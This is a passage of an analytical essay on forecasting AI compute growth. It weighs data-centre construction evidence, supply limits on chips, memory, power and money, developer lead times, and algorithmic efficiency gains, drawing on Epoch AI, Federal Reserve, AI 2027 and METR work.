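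New sites were therefore unlikely to exceed the ceiling, unless Epoch AI had missed one already under construction. It says it reviewed every known data centre that could plausibly take the record through expansion or new building. Its coverage is less complete abroad, but it reported in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, the one large Chinese site it has examined closely, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

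The June analysis was weakest on expansion. It predicted that no data centre would have "meaningfully greater capacity than Colossus 2" until the second half of 2027. Read literally, this allows Colossus 2 itself to grow, but there was no step for it in the list after 1.1 million. A satellite image taken four days after publication showed a third building there with half its roof on. In August, Epoch AI expected that building to be finished in late February 2027.

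Part of the new capacity came early. On 6 November Epoch AI still put the site at 946 MW of IT power, but by the end of the month it put the site at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. The fitted curve gives 1.4 million H100e for that date. The plateau had been expected to last 15 months but lasted about five, no longer than the longest earlier wait for a new record. The record was back on trend a year ahead of schedule.

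This counts against the June list, but less clearly against the method. The extra capacity came from a building at the best-watched site in the world, and its roof was visible eight months before the building was due for completion. A ceiling has to allow for everything that can still happen at known sites, including buildings without an announced date. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, if the power and cooling are ready. The roof was half-finished in mid-June, and 150 days from then is mid-November. A forecaster who applied that rule to every visible roof, whatever the owner's schedule, would have set a higher ceiling in June, and it would have been correct.

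The same rule helps with forecasts for July 2027. A building that still has no roof at the start of February 2027 is unlikely to be running by 1 July, so a forecaster who checks the images in February will have a much firmer upper limit than they could get from any list in 2026.

Installing faster chips is the other way to exceed the ceiling, and satellite images don't show which chips a site uses. The ceiling is therefore firmer in megawatts than in H100e. Colossus 2, for example, has about 285 MW still to come. At the efficiency of the B200s and B300s that Epoch AI assumes for the site, this would bring it to the projected 1.8 million H100e. The Rubin chips that Epoch AI expected in July for the first phase of QTS Cedar Rapids would have provided about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, nearly twice as much. With Rubin chips, the same 285 MW would bring Colossus 2 to 2.1 million H100e.

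The evidence at the end of November 2026 gives a lopsided forecast for the July 2027 record. The record is very unlikely to be below 1.475 million H100e, because that much is already running. The most likely figure is around 1.8 million. It could reach 2.1 million with newer chips, or somewhat more if Goodnight or QTS Cedar Rapids opens a large part of its capacity early. The 2.9 million predicted by the trend is still hard to reach, because no known site is due to have that much by then.

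### Beyond the lead time

In later years of a forecast, unannounced sites matter more, so a list of known sites no longer sets an upper limit. It is closer to a lower limit, but an unreliable one, because some listed sites will fail. Epoch AI says its dataset probably covers the true record sites only from 2024 to 2028, although it includes projects out to 2030.

The Federal Reserve staff model shows how quickly this happens. Brandsaas and colleagues had building plans up to September 2025. A project typically spends about 11 months in planning, so one that entered the records after that date would add almost nothing to investment before the second half of 2026. Up to then, existing plans nearly settle the forecast. To go further, the economists had to assume how many new plans would arrive. They tried a quarter of the average monthly number since January 2024, the same number, and twice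 that number, keeping the average size of a project constant:

| Flow of new plans | Investment, late 2026 ($ billion a year) | Investment, late 2027 ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the 2024–2025 average | 413 | 357 |
| Same as the average | 464 | 612 |
| Twice the average | 526 | 921 |

The highest investment figure for late 2026 is 1.3 times the lowest. For late 2027, it is 2.6 times the lowest, with a range of roughly $360 billion to $930 billion in the paper's summary. A rough linear extrapolation from the three scenarios to one with no new plans suggests that, in the middle scenario, projects that didn't yet exist account for about 14% of investment in late 2026 and just over half in late 2027.

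The middle scenario assumes that the flow of new plans stops growing, so investment growth slows sharply, from 2.6 times in 2026 to 1.3 times in 2027. This is not a neutral forecast, and it even has plans arriving more slowly than they did in 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues report almost $300 billion of new plans in 2024 and over $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. That averages $57 billion a month over the whole period, but $100 billion a month in 2025 alone. Doubling the average, as the "optimistic" scenario does, therefore gives only slightly more than the 2025 pace. Even a model that counts individual projects depends on the trend, because forecasters must assume how fast new plans will arrive, and past growth is most of the evidence for that.

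Computing capacity arrives later than the spending. At the average pace of large projects in the Federal Reserve sample, a project announced today would open in about three years. For typical builders, a complete list of announcements would therefore cover most capacity for longer than the investment figures suggest. But the fastest builder sets the record, and Colossus 2 took it less than a year and a half after land clearing began. A forecast for the record site should start giving the trend more weight again after about a year and rely mostly on it after two or three. Known plans stay useful for longer when forecasting the total capacity of ordinary sites.

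Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, combines growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced projects, but uses them for different purposes. Its global forecast starts from about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the beginning of 2026, growing 2.2 times a year. It assumes that bottlenecks, mainly in the machines that print the most advanced chips, will slow growth to 1.25 times a year by 2031. The result is about 370 GW. Steady growth of 2.2 times a year would give roughly 1,500 GW after five years, so the assumed slowdown removes about three quarters of the total. The global figure does not visibly depend on individual projects.

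Europe 2031 forecasts Europe's AI data-centre capacity by adding up existing and announced sites of 10 MW or more, which gives about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. It assumes that developers will mostly build what they have announced. It acknowledges that some projects may never be built and that others aren't public yet, but argues that these biases "partly balance each other out".

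Failed projects and unannounced ones can't offset each other in every year. In the near term, nearly every project that could open is already public, so failures dominate and the sum of announced projects is too high. By 2031, many of the operating data centres will be ones that nobody has announced yet, so the sum is too low. The forecast fits this pattern, with Europe's share of world compute rising from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then falling to slightly above 5% in 2031. Europe's share may really rise and fall like that. But the method would produce a similar pattern even if the share never changed, because the list has fewer European projects after 2028 while the world total keeps growing along its curve.

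The figure for 2031 could still be about right. If a third of the European capacity listed for 2028 fails, as a third of US plans have in the past, Europe's share that year would be a little over 5% instead of 8%. If new projects then keep pace with the rest of the world, Europe would have about 20 of the 370 GW in 2031, almost the same as the published figure, and the peak in 2028 would disappear.

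## Supply limits that can slow or cap the trend

A supply limit is the most capacity that companies could have by a certain date, even if their project schedules include more. If the world's factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for only 20 million AI chips next year, companies can't install 30 million, even if they have the money and the buildings. Such limits matter most beyond the two or three years that known building sites cover.

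### The minimum rule

The rule that limits one company to the smaller of its chips and its powered buildings also applies to the whole industry, with money as a further limit:

feasible compute = the smallest of (compute the chip supply allows, compute the power supply allows, compute the money allows, …)

When the limits are uncertain, taking the smallest of their medians overestimates the overall limit. Suppose the chip supply and the power supply are independent and each has a median of 100 million H100e. The chance that both exceed 100 million is then only one in four. If the 80% range for each extends a factor of 3 in either direction, the median of the smaller supply is about 63 million. With four such limits, the median of the smallest is about 43 million.

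Project managers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. ENR's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* gives the example of two parallel tasks with the same median duration. Each has a 50% chance of running longer than that, but the whole job has a 75% chance.

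Real supply limits are seldom independent, because a boom in demand encourages investment in all of them. For two normally distributed limits with correlation *ρ*, the chance that both exceed their medians is:

1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*) ÷ 2π

A correlation of 0.5 raises it from one in four to one in three.

Under this rule, each limit a forecaster adds can lower the forecast but never raise it, so a forecaster who counts bottlenecks but not the ways around them will forecast too little compute.

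### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The first full attempt to apply this rule to AI was a 2024 study by Epoch AI of how large training runs could be in 2030. The largest at the time used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and the trend was growth of 4 times a year, which would give 2×10²⁹ after six years. Epoch AI estimated four limits, with 80% ranges:

| Limit | Supply available for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
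|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Set by delays between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

For power, Epoch AI started with about 40 GW of US data centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or about 8 GW. The range around this figure is wide partly because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. Total growth of 10% a year would leave only about 12 GW for AI, while 20% would leave about 60 GW.

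The chip estimate assumes that GPU production will grow by 30–100% a year, in line with growth in the production of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The median estimate of 100 million H100-equivalent GPUs would allow a training run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP.

The data limit comes from a rule of thumb that efficient training uses 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of a model's parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so:

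FLOP = 6 × tokens² ÷ 20

The roughly 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web would therefore support a run of 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video add more data. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, a 50-fold uncertainty in data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty in compute, so the data limit has the widest range.

Latency limits how many batches of data fit into a training run of fixed length, however many chips a developer has, because each batch has to finish before the next one starts. This limit is far enough away to ignore for now.

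Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be possible by 2030, so the trend could continue. It expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. "Likely" is a little generous under the minimum rule. On a log scale, 2×10²⁹ FLOP is the midpoint of the power range, so power alone would allow such a run only about half the time. If the other ranges are lognormal, chips and data would each allow it about 80% of the time, and latency almost always would. If the four limits were independent, the chance that all of them allow it would be about one in three. Epoch AI's model instead assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in GPU production, which raises the chance slightly. Epoch AI's deliberately conservative supply estimates are a better defence of "likely".

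### Which inputs events have overtaken

The 2024 study's power estimates turned out to be conservative. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, as much as the study projected for the United States in 2030. Anthropic, which would use some of the power itself, expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Cleanview counts 123 GW of US data centres of all kinds operating or under construction, well above the 90 GW in the study's central case. The study also projected that the largest campus in 2030 would have between 1 and 5 GW, and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW in 2026.

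Epoch AI based its estimate of feasible growth in power supply partly on utilities' forecasts of actual growth, and warned that this was arguably conservative. Utilities normally plan for the demand they expect, which may be much less than the most they could supply. Much of the estimated power limit was therefore closer to planned growth for the whole grid than to a maximum. Many published supply limits have the same weakness, including those based on chip factories' expansion plans.

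Other changes since 2024 have tightened the limits. The study assumed that new electrical transformers could take up to two years to arrive, while NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives a figure of four or five years. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has also risen, from 4 times a year to 5. At that rate, training compute would grow from Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 to 1.6×10³⁰ FLOP in 2030. That is eight times the study's target and near the top of the range it estimated power supplies could support, so a larger power supply doesn't necessarily leave more room above the trend.

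The data limit may also be closer. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, points out that many models now use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, and that training these efficiently could take 240 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. In that case, 500 trillion tokens would support a run of only about 6×10²⁷ FLOP. Repeating the text five times, which the post says is almost as good as having five times as much text, would raise this to about 1.6×10²⁹ FLOP.

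The chip estimate has held up best. Production growth of 30–100% a year, combined with the study's assumption that new chips get 44% faster each year, implies that the capacity added each year grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. The actual factor since 2024 has been 2.5.

### AI 2027's forecast of chip production

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) applies the minimum rule to the chip supply chain. He wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. (It is separate from Europe 2031's forecast of the same name.) Dean divides growth in compute into two factors:

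growth in compute = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production = 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2 times a year

He rounds this up to 2.25, which takes the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million at the end of 2027.

Efficiency here means speed per unit of chip area. The growth rate of 1.35 times a year continues a historical trend, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but to have 2.4 times the area, making it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area. Three years of growth at 1.35 times a year gives about the same increase.

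The 1.65 is the growth in the total area of AI chips that factories produce. It depends on the slowest of three steps: making the silicon wafers, packaging the chips and making the high-bandwidth memory. Wafers were plentiful. AI chips used at most 3% of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, in 2023. Dean therefore thought packaging and memory would set the pace until the end of 2027:

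| | Packaging | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reported expansion in 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Main supplier's projection for later years | 1.6 times a year | 1.6 times a year |
| Dean's forecast before difficulty | 2 times a year | 2 times a year |
| After dividing by 1.2 for difficulty | 1.65 times a year | 1.65 times a year |

Dean expected suppliers to beat their projections because they had just expanded much faster than the projected rate. He then made a deduction because newer chips and memory stacks are harder to make, so a smaller share of them work and factories have to change their production lines. A year of evidence supports the first adjustment, but Dean gives no calculation for the 1.2 he used in the second. The two nearly cancel, so the final 1.65 is almost the same as the suppliers' own 1.6. With only the first adjustment, compute would grow 2.7 times a year,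 and with only the second, 1.8 times.

Packaging and memory also happen to be two limits with the same median. If each growth rate is uncertain by about as much as Epoch AI's range of 30–100%, and the two are independent, the median growth of the slower one is about 1.5 times a year instead of 1.65. After three years, output would be about a quarter lower. The true effect is probably smaller, because both suppliers respond to the same customers. Still, a forecast that uses 1.65 for each and 1.65 for the minimum leaves no room for one of them to fall behind. (Dean's projected total for the end of 2025, 18 million H100e, was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million sold.)

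Wafers become the limit after 2027 in this model. By then, AI chips will use so much of TSMC's advanced capacity that further growth will require new factories, so Dean expects production growth to slow to about 1.25 times a year. Unless efficiency gains speed up, the compute added each year would then be only 1.7 times the previous year's. A trend fitted to earlier years would not show this slowdown, because growth in those years came from AI chips taking over spare capacity, which can happen only once.

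### How longer lead times slow growth

Even if nothing caps the total, larger projects take longer. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, estimated the lead time for different amounts of investment by a single AI developer:

| Investment | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
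| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

They derive a rule from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A line through the midpoints gives 1.15 years per tenfold increase, or 0.8 without the row for the new chip factory, so the rule is a fair summary but depends a good deal on that row.

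Edelman and Ho then apply the rule to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it to reach that amount around 2035.

The delay reaches five years because Edelman and Ho assume that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once. They expect investors to pay for one expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next, so the delays add up. If OpenAI planned the whole expansion today, it would finish only 1.8 years late. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 factors of ten, so the rule adds 1.8 years to the lead time.

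The article explains the rule in words, and this formula approximately reproduces its result:

total delay = ½ × *a* × *n* × log₁₀ *R*

*R* is how many times larger the target is than today's compute, *n* is the number of years the old trend would take to get there, and *a* is the lead time in years that each tenfold increase adds. On the old trend, compute expands by a factor of 2.2 each year, and reaching a trillion dollars takes 5.3 such expansions. The extra lead time rises from zero to 1.8 years, averaging 0.9 years per expansion, so the total delay is 5.3 × 0.9, or about 4.9 years. Growth slows gradually, and by the time OpenAI reaches a trillion dollars, each expansion takes 2.8 years instead of one, and growth has fallen from 2.2 times a year to 1.3.

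Near the end of the article, Edelman and Ho say the effect may be smaller, with lead times increasing "by 4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase. Neither figure matches the one-year increase they use earlier. The formula gives a delay of 3.2 years for 8 months and 1.6 years for 4 months, so choosing the lower figure halves the delay.

Whether investors really wait matters more. If they pay for the next expansion before the last one has earned anything, the delays overlap and the total delay falls towards the 1.8 years of a single shift. In 2026 they weren't waiting much. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That growth is faster than the 2.2 times a year from which the rule starts, but it doesn't refute the rule, which predicts very little delay in the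 first year.

Builders can also shorten lead times. Edelman and Ho mention that xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in its June 2026 list, Epoch AI expected the site to take the record around the start of 2028.

### When developers run out of other people's compute

The lead-time rule applies to a developer's total compute. Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved chips to training from other uses. On a larger scale, a developer can similarly take compute from the rest of the world.

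Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4 times a year, while the world's stock tripled. If those rates continue, the time before the two companies' share reaches some ceiling is:

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

Starting from 20%, with the developers growing 4 times a year:

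| Growth of the world's stock | Share reaches 50% | Share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | After 3.2 years | After 5.6 years |
| 2.6 times a year | After 2.1 years | After 3.7 years |

Epoch AI uses the first row. The second row uses the stock's growth in the year to mid-2026, which brings the limit much closer. A share of 100% is impossible in practice, since Google and Meta need chips for search and advertising, and other developers want some too. About 50% is a more realistic ceiling for two companies, and they could reach it in 2028.

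From then on, the two companies can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Their growth would fall from 4x a year to 2.6x or less, even with no problems at factories or power plants. The slowdown would show up in forecasts of developers' compute and of training runs, but not in the world's stock, which doesn't depend on who uses it.

Dean's forecast includes the same effect. It has the leading developer's compute growing 3.4-fold a year through 2027, because the world's stock of compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the developer's share of it grows 1.5-fold. That share rises from 5% in 2024 to about 20% by the end of 2027, so a rising share can't keep adding to the developer's growth for long.

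Developers already appear to be competing for a limited supply. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Higher prices shift compute from other users to the developers, which eases the limit for them but uses up their room to grow sooner. The alternative is to speed up construction worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4 times a year this way would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Investment in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion, which is already almost 1% of the world's economic output.

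### Money

Capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) has been growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has been growing by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon was already close to that point, with free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) of $1.2 billion over the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

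If these companies could spend no more than their cash flow from now on, their spending could grow only 23% a year. Assuming each dollar buys 35% more compute each year, the compute they add annually would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 2.3.

Analysts expect a sharper change. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth through 2030. With the same gain in compute per dollar, annual additions of compute in 2030 would be about 5 times those of 2026, compared with 39 times if additions grew by a factor of 2.5 each year.

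But the consensus forecast for 2026 isn't a limit, and it has been badly wrong, rising from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Companies can also spend more than they earn by borrowing or selling shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion.

AI developers have less money of their own, so financing is more likely to limit their compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $34.5 billion of that pays for the first gigawatt of TPUs in Broadcom's 20 GW plan. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments are meant to cover the debt. Another $15.2 billion funds five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The article concludes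 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

That seems right for deals of this size, but most of the lenders weren't relying on Anthropic alone. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, the main part of which pays 5.75% interest. Without that promise, lenders put up only $4.5 billion and wanted 8.5%. To finance all 20 GW on the same terms, Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $600 billion, or about seven years of its AI chip revenue at the rate it forecast in 2026. Other companies could share the risk, but if AI revenue disappointed, all the guarantors would be in trouble at the same time.

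The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion for a gigawatt of capacity and a McKinsey projection that would require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. That total is more attainable than it sounds, because the consensus figures for 2026 to 2030 already add up to about $5.4 trillion, although some of that will go on things other than AI.

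*Slowdown After 2028* calculates what would happen if spending stopped growing. The largest training systems have become 3.55 times as powerful and 2.35 times as expensive each year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the author considers implausible unless AI has become far more useful by then. With flat budgets, growth would fall to 1.4 times a year, the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years. A commenter who starts from chip supply instead gets growth of 1.56 times a year (1.3 from production and 1.2 from better chips), which would reduce the 22 years to 17. Commenters also expect Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, making chips cheaper, but the author replies that this would save less than three years.

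### Memory and power

Spending more can ease a memory shortage only slowly. Three companies make nearly all memory, and a shortage has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to the investment bank Jefferies in *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). AI companies can outbid makers of phones and laptops, which encourages memory companies to switch production lines from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind. Much of the growth in 2024 came from such switching, Epoch AI noted at the time. Once the switching is done, further growth needs new factories. If memory factories take as long as other advanced chip factories, one that a company decides to build in 2027 won't produce much before 2031.

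Opinions about power differ much more. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the binding constraint and reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, is also worried that builders can't get enough power. But Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary, the analyst Dylan Patel expects memory and logic chips to be the real limits, because he thinks the United States can easily add 20 GW of power a year.

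People disagree partly because they mean different limits. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. A seven-year wait applies to sites that need a grid connection in one crowded region. A builder can go elsewhere, or install gas turbines as xAI did. That costs more, but the extra cost is small compared with the price of the chips. In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, and the H100s it powers cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. Even at three times that price, the plant would cost only about 16% as much as the chips.

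If a single site faces a long wait for a grid connection, a forecaster should check whether the builder has another source of power. For the US as a whole, the speed of construction is a better guide. Cleanview counted 38 GW of US data centres that developers started building in the year to October 2026, almost twice the 20 GW a year that Patel thinks the country can easily power. If both figures are right, power could hold back the data centres due in 2028, even though it did not stop earlier ones.

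## Adding algorithmic efficiency to an adjusted compute forecast

Chip orders and building sites are evidence about hardware only. What a developer can do with its hardware also depends on algorithmic efficiency, so a forecast of AI capabilities needs effective compute, the product of physical compute and the gain in efficiency. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

ln(effective growth) = ln(physical growth) + ln(efficiency growth)

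Suppose a developer's physical compute quadruples each year, about the rate Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, while algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 12 a year. If a shortage of chips or money cuts physical growth to a factor of 2.5 and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows by a factor of 7.5.

On a log scale, the growth rate of physical compute has fallen by 34%, but that of effective compute has fallen by only 19%. Three years at the old rate would have multiplied effective compute by 1,728. At the new rate, the same increase takes 3.7 years, about eight months longer. Without any efficiency gains, the same hardware slowdown would delay three years' growth by 18 months.

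### Why estimates of efficiency differ so much

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, an early attempt to measure it, found that the compute needed for a certain level of image recognition halved every 17 months, a gain of 1.6 times a year. In translation, a newer design needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier, or about 4 times less each year. For the video game Dota 2, the saving was fivefold in three months, which would compound to 625-fold a year, though it would be rash to extrapolate from so short a period.

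The usual estimate for language models, that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which compared how much compute models needed to predict text equally well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times.

Even that history is less steady than a single rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, or 2.7 times a year, with its own measurements on small models. It finds that the gain for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP could be as little as 20-fold over a decade, or 1.35 times a year. Most of the difference comes from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch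 to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. A forecaster who extends the 3-times trend therefore assumes more changes of that size, or many smaller ones that add up to the same gain.

Newer estimates use broader measures of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 6× a year, with a range of 1× (no progress) to 50×. The highest estimates, 16× to 60× a year, come from a December 2025 analysis of catch-up progress by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that followers need to match what the leaders can already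 do. These rates are probably too high for forecasting a frontier developer's effective compute, because followers can copy known methods and train on the leaders' outputs, while a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy.

The latest evidence is indirect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It reported in November 2026 that the company's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

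To estimate roughly what that could mean for efficiency, suppose Anthropic's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, and Anthropic's score rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. If scores then rise 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must be growing by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, a year. If physical compute still grew 4-fold a year, efficiency must have improved 28-fold a year. The ends of METR's interval give efficiency improvements of 10-fold and 260-fold a year.

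This finding does not justify using 28 in a forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. But the finding makes it hard to treat 3 times a year as a safe default for late 2026.

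### When efficiency matters more than construction sites

If errors in the hardware forecast and the efficiency forecast are independent, their variances add:

variance of ln(effective compute) = *u*² + *h*²*v*²

Here *u* is the spread of the error in the logarithm of physical compute, *v* is the spread in the logarithm of the annual efficiency gain, and *h* is the number of years ahead. The efficiency term grows with the square of *h* because an error in the annual rate compounds.

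Suppose a forecaster is predicting a developer's effective compute two years from now. Before looking at any construction sites, they have a 90% interval for physical compute that extends a factor of 2 in either direction. Studying the sites narrows it to a factor of 1.5. If the ranges for efficiency are also 90% intervals, the interval for effective compute extends by these factors:

| Annual efficiency gain | Before studying sites | After studying sites |
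|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 2 | 1.5 |
| Between 2 and 6 times | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Between 1 and 50 times | 53 | 51 |

With the widest efficiency range, months of work on satellite images make almost no difference. Once the forecaster has studied the sites, uncertainty about efficiency exceeds the remaining uncertainty about hardware after about nine months if the range is 2 to 6, and after less than three months if it is 1 to 50.

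Data on construction sites is still useful for questions that don't depend on the efficiency term, such as forecasting electricity demand or comparing two hardware scenarios with the same efficiency. In the example at the start of this section, effective compute after three years is 4.1 times lower with the slowdown than without it, whether efficiency improves by a factor of 2 or 50 a year. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure of the factor by which a hardware slowdown would reduce effective compute while having little idea how much there would be without the slowdown. This assumes that slower hardware growth doesn't affect efficiency.

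### Does efficiency slow down with the hardware?

Forecasters have often treated efficiency as a separate, steady trend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, an influential forecast of when AI would match human abilities, combined past growth in compute, planned data centres and a constant rate of algorithmic progress. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In their Epoch AI article on lead times, Edelman and Ho expected a compute slowdown to force developers to run fewer or smaller experiments. Some known methods, such as the Transformer, also improve efficiency more at larger scales, so smaller training runs would benefit less from them even if research continued as before.

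Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if experiments are the only constraint. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The model has two equations:

time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

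*C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The function *F* converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. That ratio can stay constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires:

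growth rate of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of *E*

If experiments get a constant share of compute, slower hardware growth slows efficiency gains by the same proportion. Whitfill and colleagues expect this effect to take months rather than years. They also assume *F* is a power law, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

In the earlier example, a 34% fall in the logarithmic growth of hardware reduces the annual gain in efficiency from 3 times to 2.1 times. Effective growth falls from 12 times a year to 5.2 rather than 7.5, and the delay after three years' growth is 18 months rather than eight. If the two errors in the two-year forecast had a correlation of 0.5, the interval's factor would also widen from 3.7 to 4.8, because shortfalls in hardware and efficiency would tend to occur together.

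Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows after about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The dates are mainly illustrative and assume that compute spending keeps growing after 2030 at the rate OpenAI projects for 2029–2030.

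Their experimental test covers only the first equation. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If they do, the delays get longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

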